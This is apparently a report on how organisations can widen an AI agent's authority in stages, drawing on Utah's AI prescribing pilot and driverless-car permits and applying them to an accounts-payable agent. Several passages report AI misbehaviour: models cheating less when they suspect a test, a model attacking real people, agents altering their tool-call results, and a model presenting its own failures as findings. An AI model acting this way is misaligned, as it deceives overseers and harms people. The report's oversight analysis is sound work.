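About seven months in, Doctronic was still in stage one, so a physician was approving everything, but the programme around it had grown faster. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies with pilots in October and says two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state has also authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Mello had warned of this kind of expansion, in which a tool is accepted for one use and then applied to others with less scrutiny. Requiring a separate permission for each new use, starting again with full review, is a reasonable protection against it.

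Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to a year, so the pilot needed the office's consent to continue past October 2026. It also depended on federal regulators, because a state cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal rules do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

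### Levels of driving automation and where they apply

Regulators of automated driving have a shared vocabulary that medicine lacks. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
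| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and stops safely by itself if it has to | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its maker designed it for. In 2021, when California first let the robotaxi company Cruise offer rides without a driver, the domain was certain streets of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, in nothing worse than light rain or light fog.

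A vehicle's level indicates little about its risk unless its domain is also specified. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be Level 4. The level describes who is responsible for noticing trouble, not how well the vehicle drives. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters so much because from Level 3 on, the person is allowed to look away.

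### California's permits

California grants authority in steps, and a company applies separately for each. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits:

| Permit | Who is in the car | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained employee who can take over | $5 million of insurance or other security |
| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel | A remote link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and notice to local authorities |
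| Deployment | Members of the public | A declared operational design domain and a recorder that keeps the data from before a crash |

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company needs new approval to widen its operating conditions, for example from city streets to motorways.

Companies that test vehicles must report collisions within 10 days and file a yearly count of disengagements, the occasions when the driver took over or the system handed back control. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety because a company can lower its count by testing on easy roads, and a nervous test driver can raise it. Companies also no longer had to count disengagements after deployment, when the cars had the most authority.

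#### The suspension of Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet while it investigated.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as designed for such cases, pulled over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

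Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver at the wheel.

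The company then recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. That December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Separate permits let the DMV withdraw the riskiest authority and leave the rest, so Cruise could in principle have worked its way back up. But the suspension took 22 days because the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence. The crash also shows that a fallback needs as much testing as normal operation, since pulling over, which is sensible after most collisions, was the worst thing to do after this one.

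#### The rules in 2026

The system is still based on stepwise permits. Police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer and emergency services to direct a company to keep its cars out of an area.

The DMV proposed broader changes in April 2025. Its draft would open the permits to heavy trucks, require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars and extend the reporting duties. It would also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions without suspending the permit. Milder sanctions are useful because a regulator that can only shut a company down will hesitate to act on small problems.

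### The UN regulation

Japan, most of Europe and many other countries follow vehicle rules agreed at a United Nations forum, and a car approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first to cover Level 3. It allowed a system to drive in its lane at up to 60 kilometres an hour on motorway-type roads without pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. An amendment that took effect two years later raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed lane changes.

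A regulation for a single function doesn't cover a robotaxi, so the forum's experts drafted a general one for automated driving. They endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote due in June. If adopted then, it would normally take effect in early 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in its domain. The benchmark for safety is a competent and careful human driver. Authorities also audit how the company manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and receive reports once it is in use.

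The United States relies more than the UN approach does on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, with recalls if something goes wrong. The UN approach finds more problems before a car reaches the road, but its rules take years to agree on.

### Why the two sectors watch for different errors

Regulators in medicine and road transport have arrived at much the same procedure. They permit a limited use and widen it after each stage, but they have to catch quite different errors.

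| | AI in medicine | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo an error? | Often, if someone notices. A physician can stop a drug, and a second screening can find a missed disease | Rarely after a collision |
| How much data is there? | 900 patients in the IDx-DR trial, and 250 in the first stage of Doctronic's plan | Waymo alone had passed 100 million driverless miles by late 2025 |
| Who detects an error? | A reviewing physician, a pharmacist, or a patient who may not know that anything is wrong | The people in and around the car, usually at once |

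An automated car's serious errors are obvious, so its regulator can learn a lot from crash reports if the company is honest about them. Harm from a bad prescription renewal may look like the natural course of an illness, so it is essential that physicians review a sample of renewals in Utah's third stage. Watching 5% of uneventful taxi rides would teach a reviewer much less. How many patients or miles would be enough to justify the next stage is a separate statistical question.

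### What carries over to general-purpose agents

The operational design domain is the most useful idea to borrow. For the accounts-payable agent, it might be invoices in English and in dollars, from suppliers the company has paid at least three times, on days when the order system is working. The agent would hand any invoice outside this domain to a clerk, the equivalent of a vehicle's safe stop. The payment system, not the agent, should check whether an invoice is inside the domain, just as it checks the payment limits.

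The idea is harder to apply to general-purpose agents because people value them for tasks that nobody listed. A robotaxi does one task on many streets, whereas an office agent may write contracts and reconcile accounts, and evidence from one task is of little use in judging how well it does the other. An organisation can still authorise such an agent one domain at a time, as Utah did with renewals and acne, but each new domain should start near the first stage again, so some tasks will have to wait.

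Models also change faster than these permissions were designed to handle. IDx-DR reached version 2.3 four years after its first authorisation, whereas a company that rents a model may get a new one every few months. Something like a change control plan would suit this pace, because a full trial each time is unrealistic and carrying the old permission over untested would be careless. The company could decide in advance that a new model may take over invoice matching if it gets at least as many of 500 stored invoices right as the old one and resists the same planted instructions. Each test would include some fresh invoices to keep it current. A new tool or a higher payment limit would fall outside the plan and need a decision by the finance director.

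In both fields, outsiders can notice an agent's mistakes, and this safeguard is harder for a company to copy. Pharmacists see Utah's AI prescription renewals before patients take the pills, and anyone on the pavement can film a robotaxi. When an office agent applies the wrong discount, suppliers may be the only people who can see the error, and they don't know that an agent was involved. Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. A company could print a similar line on every remittance notice, with the name of a clerk who can correct the payment, and include the complaints in its safety data.

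## How much evidence justifies more authority

A finance director who wants to stop approving the accounts-payable agent's payments has to decide how many correct payments the agent must make first. The number depends on the error rate the company can tolerate, and for the worst errors no trial is long enough.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent makes *n* payments without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the payments are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

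*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true error rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. So 300 clean payments support an error rate below 1%, and 30,000 support one below 1 in 10,000.

The company can calculate the error rate it needs from the earlier expected-loss figures. A payment error costs it $269 on average, and review is worth its cost only if the expected loss exceeds $5 per payment. The break-even error rate is therefore 1.9%, and the company would need about 160 error-free payments to support it. A wrong change to bank details costs $2,519 on average, so the break-even rate is 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 error-free changes to support. At 20 changes a month, that would take more than six years.

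Requiring a perfect record rejects many good agents. A longer test that allows a few errors supports the same bound and is fairer:

| Errors allowed | Payments needed to support a rate below 1% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 97% |

Before the test starts, the director has to choose its length and the number of errors allowed. If the company restarts the count after every error, almost any agent will pass eventually. An agent that gets 2% of payments wrong needs about 21,000 payments, on average, to produce 300 correct ones in a row. At 400 payments a day, that would take under three months.

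The rule also holds only if someone would have noticed any error. If the clerk catches only 60% of errors, 300 payments with no reported errors support an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate, not 1%.

Independence between trials is the assumption most likely to fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a methods page from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example from an older model, GPT-5. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same task again therefore adds little evidence. In accounts payable, 300 invoices from ten suppliers may amount to only ten trials if the agent's errors depend on each supplier's layout. Even if the agent makes no errors in those ten trials, it could still fail on a quarter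 of all layouts.

### How small error rates add up

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 actions without an error. How much this matters depends on whether the actions rely on each other. In 1,000 separate payments, the agent makes one error on average, and a clerk can correct it. In a chain of 1,000 steps, such as moving the supplier register to a new system, one early error can make every later step wrong.

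To have a 99% chance of finishing the chain cleanly, the agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, and supporting that rate would take 300,000 clean steps. Adding checks along the way is easier. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors in time to fix them, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%.

### Harms too rare to rule out by trial

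In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

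The accounts-payable agent has the same problem. If the company can accept a ruinous chain of errors at most once in ten million payments, it would need a record of 30 million payments without one. At 100,000 payments a year, that would take 300 years.

Limits on damage, such as the $50,000 daily cap, are the best substitute for such a trial. The director only needs to know that the cap works, which a few tests can show because ordinary software applies a fixed rule the same way each time. A formal proof can replace tests for the most important limits.

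Near misses are also useful evidence, because they are much more common than disasters. RAND's figures included 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show in about two months that its cars injure no more people than human drivers. In accounts payable, near misses include payments a limit blocked and mistaken payments a clerk cancelled before the bank released the money. A rise in near misses is a warning, but a low number is weaker evidence of safety, because the worst failures may have causes that never produce a near miss.

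A large record of harmless behavior can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the four known incidents in which its models broke into real systems and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. But the first scan had covered only the 141,000 or so runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and three of those led to incidents, or about one in 47,000. Hundreds of millions of harmless transcripts from other conditions are almost no evidence about how models behave in dangerous conditions.

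### Why evidence transfers poorly between domains

Models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely on an organization's actual work, so a company that chooses a high-scoring model still has reason to run its own tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes an index combining many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of what the group expects from an employee, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

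An earlier round in October used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few tasks can shift an average considerably. The individual failures are more informative than the average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failed task because a manager would reject or revise the work.

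Even within one index, the ranking depends on the kind of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it on software engineering. Benchmarks can therefore help a company decide which models to try, but not how much authority to give them. Epoch itself extended AI's role one task at a time. Epoch now partly automates a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

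#### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are another popular measure that people misread as grounds for giving a model autonomy. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon among public models at 27 hours in November, doubling about every 3.6 months.

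A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. Unsupervised work usually needs a far lower failure rate, so the horizon is not how long the model can safely work alone. METR also estimates horizons at 80% success, but it doesn't report them at 99% because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on 27-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. By a rough calculation from the same curve, its success rate would reach 99% on tasks of about eight minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about half a minute. These figures are too speculative to use for setting a limit, but they show how a model can succeed on day-long tasks and still make errors on short ones.

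METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In the November update, models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can settle a dispute with a supplier.

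### When the agent suspects a test

Evidence from the right domain can still mislead if the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

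A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found test awareness had shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

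*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. But if the accounts-payable agent similarly made five times as many errors in real work as in a test, 300 clean test payments would only support the claim that its error rate in real work is below 5%.

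A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

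An agent may behave better when it suspects a test, so bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A company can make good behaviour more informative by testing the agent on real invoices, with its normal tools and without mentioning a trial. It should also keep measuring errors after the trial ends, when the agent has less reason to suspect a test.

### A trial in four stages

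IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually with continuous monitoring, because nobody can anticipate every risk, and the licensed programmes in medicine and road transport work in much the same way. For routine payments of up to $5,000, where the company wants an error rate below 1%, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Proposes payments for real invoices, but software records them without sending them to the bank | At most 2 errors in 630 proposals |
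| With approval | Makes each payment after a clerk approves it | At most 2 errors in 630 proposals, counting those the clerk stopped. Every limit works, and the clerk catches planted errors |
| Alone on a small share | Makes a random 5% of the payments without approval | At most 2 errors in 630 payments |
| Wider use | Makes a quarter of the payments alone, then all of them | A continuing random sample with an error rate below 1% |

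While the agent can only propose payments, clerks should pay the invoices as usual without seeing its proposals. A second clerk then checks every case where the agent and the first clerk disagree, because the first clerk may have been wrong, and a sample of the cases where they agree, because both may have been wrong. At 400 invoices a day, the agent could finish 630 proposals in two days, but those days might not include a month-end or a part-delivery. Drawing the 630 at random from a full month gives better evidence for the same amount of checking.

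Proposals on paper cannot show errors that occur when the agent uses the bank's system, such as sending a payment again because the bank's confirmation arrived late. The approval stage reveals such errors while a clerk can still stop them, and the company has to count them rather than the approvals.

When the agent starts to act alone, software should choose the agent's invoices at random. If clerks choose, they will probably give it the easy ones, and its record won't apply to the rest. A 5% share is 20 payments a day, and a clerk can check all of them in 40 minutes before the bank releases the money at 4 p.m. This stage takes about six weeks.

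The agent gains authority only over the kind of payment tested in the trial. Invoices for $20,000 may come from different suppliers and have more complicated terms, so raising the limit requires new evidence. The director should also decide in advance which results would send the agent back a stage.

These stages still leave a good deal of uncertainty. Two errors in 630 payments is a rate of 0.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 1%. Official programmes have the same limitation. Utah's first threshold for Legion, at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests, doesn't prove 98% agreement, because the true disagreement rate could still be more than 3.5%.

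### Hedwig: learning when to ask

Instead of moving through fixed stages, an agent's software could adjust its authority continuously. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval:

1. The developer sets hard limits, such as a ban on editing certain files. Ordinary software enforces these whatever Hedwig has learned.
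2. For each remaining action, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, past approvals and refusals, and the language model's confidence.
3. In the demonstration, Hedwig goes ahead silently if the score is above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but lists the action for later inspection. Below 0.20, it stops and asks.
4. Each new approval or refusal adjusts the weights. The developer can also withdraw trust for one topic without erasing the rest.

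Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on 11 changes to a small program, for two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig learned from 20 made-up decisions by each developer, while Claude Code received their preferences as written instructions. Another model judged when each developer would want to be asked.

| Developer | Times the agent should ask | Hedwig | Claude Code |
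|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, including all 4 | Asked twice, both among the 4 |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

This was a single run with no real users, so it shows that the idea can work but not that it is safe. In a separate exercise, the weight on risky kinds of change seems to have moved the wrong way, towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards asking for the permissive one. Other features may have offset this, or the published weights may have the wrong signs.

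A more basic problem is that if a developer approves requests out of fatigue, Hedwig will learn to ask less often, which is the opposite of what the developer needs. It can also learn too quickly. In an example from Shukla and colleagues, five approvals make Hedwig less likely to ask about a file, but five trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether an action can be undone.

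Learning from approvals is therefore better suited to reducing interruptions within an agent's existing authority than to widening that authority. For the accounts-payable agent, such a system could learn which invoice queries a clerk always approves. It would be safer if it also learned from later audits, so that an approved payment counted in the agent's favour only after someone had confirmed it was correct.

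## Auditing an allocation and changing it

An agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding to widen it. A clerk who is tired of approving payments may tell the agent to stop asking for approval. A technician fixing a fault may give the agent an extra permission and forget to remove it. After a year, the allocation the finance director signed may no longer describe what the agent does.

### How authority grows in practice

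Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

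Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, noting that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's conclusion. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures can't show whether users stopped the agent when it was about to do harm.

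These figures also don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting that turns this off. But the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out, so users' habits and the product probably extended the agent's autonomy as much as better models did.

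Anthropic also had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface (API). About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. These figures have several weaknesses:

- Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records. Where they could check, Claude sometimes saw human involvement that wasn't there, so 73% is an upper bound.
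- Claude judged each call separately, so it could not detect harmless calls that add up to a harmful sequence.
- Some calls came from tests, and nearly half came from software engineering, where many errors are easy to undo.

Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, agents that take 10,000 actions a day will take 80 irreversible ones. Some human involvement was also less common in calls on the hardest tasks (67%) than in calls on the simplest (87%).

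Agents' action spaces have grown too. Stein found that tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months, but measured use by downloads because nobody could count how often agents called the tools. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages in the study. Stein counted each download as one use of every tool in the package, so a developer who installed a package just to read files also added to the count for its file-editing tool. A model sorted the tools by type, and human experts agreed with it 81% of the time.

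The study is therefore better evidence of what agents became able to do than of what they did, but it is still useful to an auditor. The number of public packages with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so a list of an agent's tools can go out of date within months. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent with a browser can do almost anything its user can do online, so an auditor can learn little about its authority from its list of tools.

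### What an audit compares

An audit compares the authority that the allocation grants, the authority that the agent's credentials allow and the authority that the agent has used. Each mismatch needs a different response:

| Mismatch | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The credentials allow more than the allocation | The agent can still change bank details because of a permission left over from a test | Remove the permission and check whether the agent ever used it |
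| The agent did more than the allocation allows | It paid one supplier $6,000 in a day | Treat it as an incident and find out why the limit failed |
| The agent has authority it doesn't use | It may email suppliers but has not done so for six months | Withdraw the authority unless it is for emergencies |
| The allocation allows more than the credentials | It may pay small invoices in euros, but the bank rejects them | Correct one or the other before staff find a workaround, such as lending the agent a clerk's password |

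The auditor should get the list of permissions from the system that issues them, not from the team that runs the agent. The central register of agents that IMDA recommends is a good place to start, but it may omit access that an agent has indirectly. For instance, an agent that can read a folder of passwords also has whatever access those passwords give.

Evidence of what the agent did should come from the bank and the payment system. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which found that agents altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the record of an agent's failures.

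### What to record about each decision

An auditor can't judge whether an allocation still makes sense unless someone wrote down why the company chose it. For the agent's routine payments, the record might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The finance director |
| Authority | Payments of up to $5,000 per supplier and $50,000 in total each day, to accounts unchanged for 30 days |
| Reasons | Errors are usually cheap to correct, and the bank holds payments until 4 p.m. |
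| Evidence | At most 2 errors in 630 payments at each stage of the trial, with the model version and the dates |
| Enforcement | The payment system rejects anything outside the limits. A tester last checked this on 1 December |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, after which every payment needs approval |
| Fallback | Three named clerks who can approve payments |

The reasons for an allocation show which later changes matter. If the bank starts releasing payments instantly, one of the two reasons no longer applies, and the director has to reconsider the allocation even if the agent has made no mistakes.

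If nobody renews the agent's authority before it expires, the agent should drop to the next lower level, because stopping it completely could leave suppliers unpaid over a forgotten deadline. Owners can come to renew out of habit, as with any other approval, so they should have to add new evidence each time, such as the error rate from the latest audit.

### How many actions to check

If an auditor checks a random share *s* of the agent's actions and recognises every error in the sample, then

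*chance of finding at least one of k errors = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.*

Checking 2% of actions finds at least one of 50 errors about 64% of the time. The chance falls quickly as errors become rarer:

| Errors in the period | Chance that a 2% sample finds one | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 2% | 95% |

If the auditor recognises only 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding any of the 50 drops from 64% to 45%.

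A sample also gives only a rough estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose the agent took 10,000 actions and the auditor finds one error in a sample of 200. The best estimate is 50, but the true number could be anywhere from one or two to about 275.

Actions that could do severe harm need fuller checks. A single fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details could cost $50,000, and a 2% sample would miss it 98% of the time. The company should therefore check all of its roughly 20 changes to bank details each month, as well as every payment blocked by a limit and the first payment to each new account. It can check a random 2% of the other 8,000 or so monthly payments. At two minutes each, these 160 payments take a little over five hours to check.

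Actions that seem safe still need random checks, because a list of severe actions covers only the dangers somebody thought of. Software should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that neither the agent nor the clerk supervising it can predict which payments an auditor will examine.

### When to review an allocation early

Some events should prompt a review before the expiry date. IMDA groups them into technical changes, changes in the business, signs of poor performance and new legal requirements. For the accounts-payable agent, the triggers might include:

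| Trigger | Why it matters | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The evidence describes the old one | Keep the old model running until the new one passes the stored tests |
| A new tool | It may create a dangerous combination, such as creating an order and then paying against it | Leave the tool off until someone has checked the combinations |
| A new data source | Outsiders may be able to write what the agent reads | Find out who can edit the source |
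| A newly published attack | The agent may be vulnerable although nothing about it has changed | Try the attack on a copy |
| An incident or near miss | A limit or a check may have failed | Reduce the agent's authority over that kind of action during the investigation |
| A falling override rate | The agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped checking | Plant errors and see how many the clerks catch |

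Reviewing every change in full would take too long, so IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. But a small change can have a large effect. In Dhuri's experiment, a short file of rules cut one coding agent's test score by almost a third. It is safer to run the same short set of stored tests after every change and start a full review if the results get worse.

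The falling override rate is the easiest trigger to misread. The company should compare it with the error rate from a separate audit before counting the clerks' approvals as evidence for giving the agent more authority.

### Withdrawing authority

Switching an agent off may leave its work half done. If the accounts-payable agent stops after sending 180 of the day's 400 payments, a clerk who doesn't know which ones went out may pay some suppliers twice and others not at all. The company could withdraw its authority in this order:

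1. Block new payments in the payment system, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop.
2. List every task in progress and decide whether to finish, cancel or reassign it. The clerks should use the bank's records for this.
3. Cancel the agent's credentials, including any it gave to sub-agents. Some tokens keep working for hours unless the issuing system revokes them.
4. Use the remaining undo window to cancel suspect payments, and tell the affected suppliers.
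5. Record who may restore the authority and what evidence they need.

Often the company has to withdraw only part of the agent's authority. If payments go wrong, the agent can keep reading and matching invoices while clerks approve the payments. This is easier if the company granted the authority in stages. One of IMDA's case studies describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding assistants only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now adding other agencies and approved tools. If one of those tools proved unsafe, GovTech could return to the first arrangement without taking the assistants away.

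It should be easier to withdraw authority than to grant it. Any clerk should be able to pause the agent, because an unnecessary pause usually just delays work by a few hours, but only the finance director should be able to restart it. Clerks will hesitate to use this power if their managers blame them for false alarms.

#### Keeping people able to take over

Withdrawing the agent's authority also requires enough people to do the work. One clerk can approve about 180 payments before the bank's cut-off, so returning all 400 to human approval takes three clerks. If the agent can't match invoices either, and each invoice takes ten minutes to process by hand, the day's work takes about 67 hours. A company that has cut its accounts staff to two people can't withdraw the agent's authority quickly, regardless of its policy.

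Those who remain may also have lost the skill, or never learned it, because agents often take over the entry-level tasks that new staff used to train on. IMDA recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough practice to keep them.

A drill can show whether the clerks could take the work back from the agent. Once a quarter, they could process a day's invoices without it while someone records their time and errors. If they finish only 100 of 400 invoices, the company needs a plan for the other 300, such as hiring temporary staff or putting overdue invoices and small suppliers first. It could also give the agent only as much work as the clerks could take back.

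### What outsiders can see and compel

A company that audits its own agent may overlook problems that would be expensive to fix, and it has little view of the model inside the agent. Outside checks can help with both, but they differ in what they can observe and enforce:

| Check | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate (a proposal) | A test copy of the agent and the developer's evidence | Nothing directly, though customers may insist on a certificate |
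| Agent insurance (a prototype) | The recorded actions in a disputed session | A fixed payment from money the provider has deposited |
| Independent review of a developer | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Nothing, but it can publish criticism |
| Incident-reporting law | Serious incidents that developers notice and report | Reports, backed by fines |
| Investigation under the EU AI Act | Information from developers, and the models themselves | Fines and limits on sales |

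#### Certificates for an agent's autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a developer give an independent body a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent never acts above a certain level of autonomy. The body runs private tests and, if they support the case, issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company could be the certifying body. The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so the developer must renew it after changing any of them, although minor updates could get a faster review.

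A certificate would help a finance director confirm that a vendor's agent stops for approval, but it wouldn't show that the agent is safe. An agent certified to ask before each payment is no safer than an unsupervised one if the clerk approves everything, and Feng and colleagues note that two agents can pose similar risks when the only difference between them is a simple approval. A single level for the whole agent is also too coarse for a company that wants it to read invoices without supervision but never change bank details. Certificates also need renewal, which could make them impractical for agents that get new tools every month.

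#### Insurance that pays when an agent breaks a promise

A company whose agent causes a loss may recover little from the agent's provider. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a company that paid $20,000 a year would get at most $20,000 back after a $50,000 loss. The provider may also hold the records that the company needs to prove its claim.

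Hua and colleagues built a prototype that addresses both problems:

1. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as never paying an account outside the supplier register. It deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions.
2. Software records each of the agent's tool calls and permission decisions. After every entry, it sends the customer a signed code computed from the record, which would reveal any later change.
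3. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim and puts down a bond. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier.
4. If the agent broke the promise, or the provider can't produce a matching record, the customer gets a fixed payment and the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

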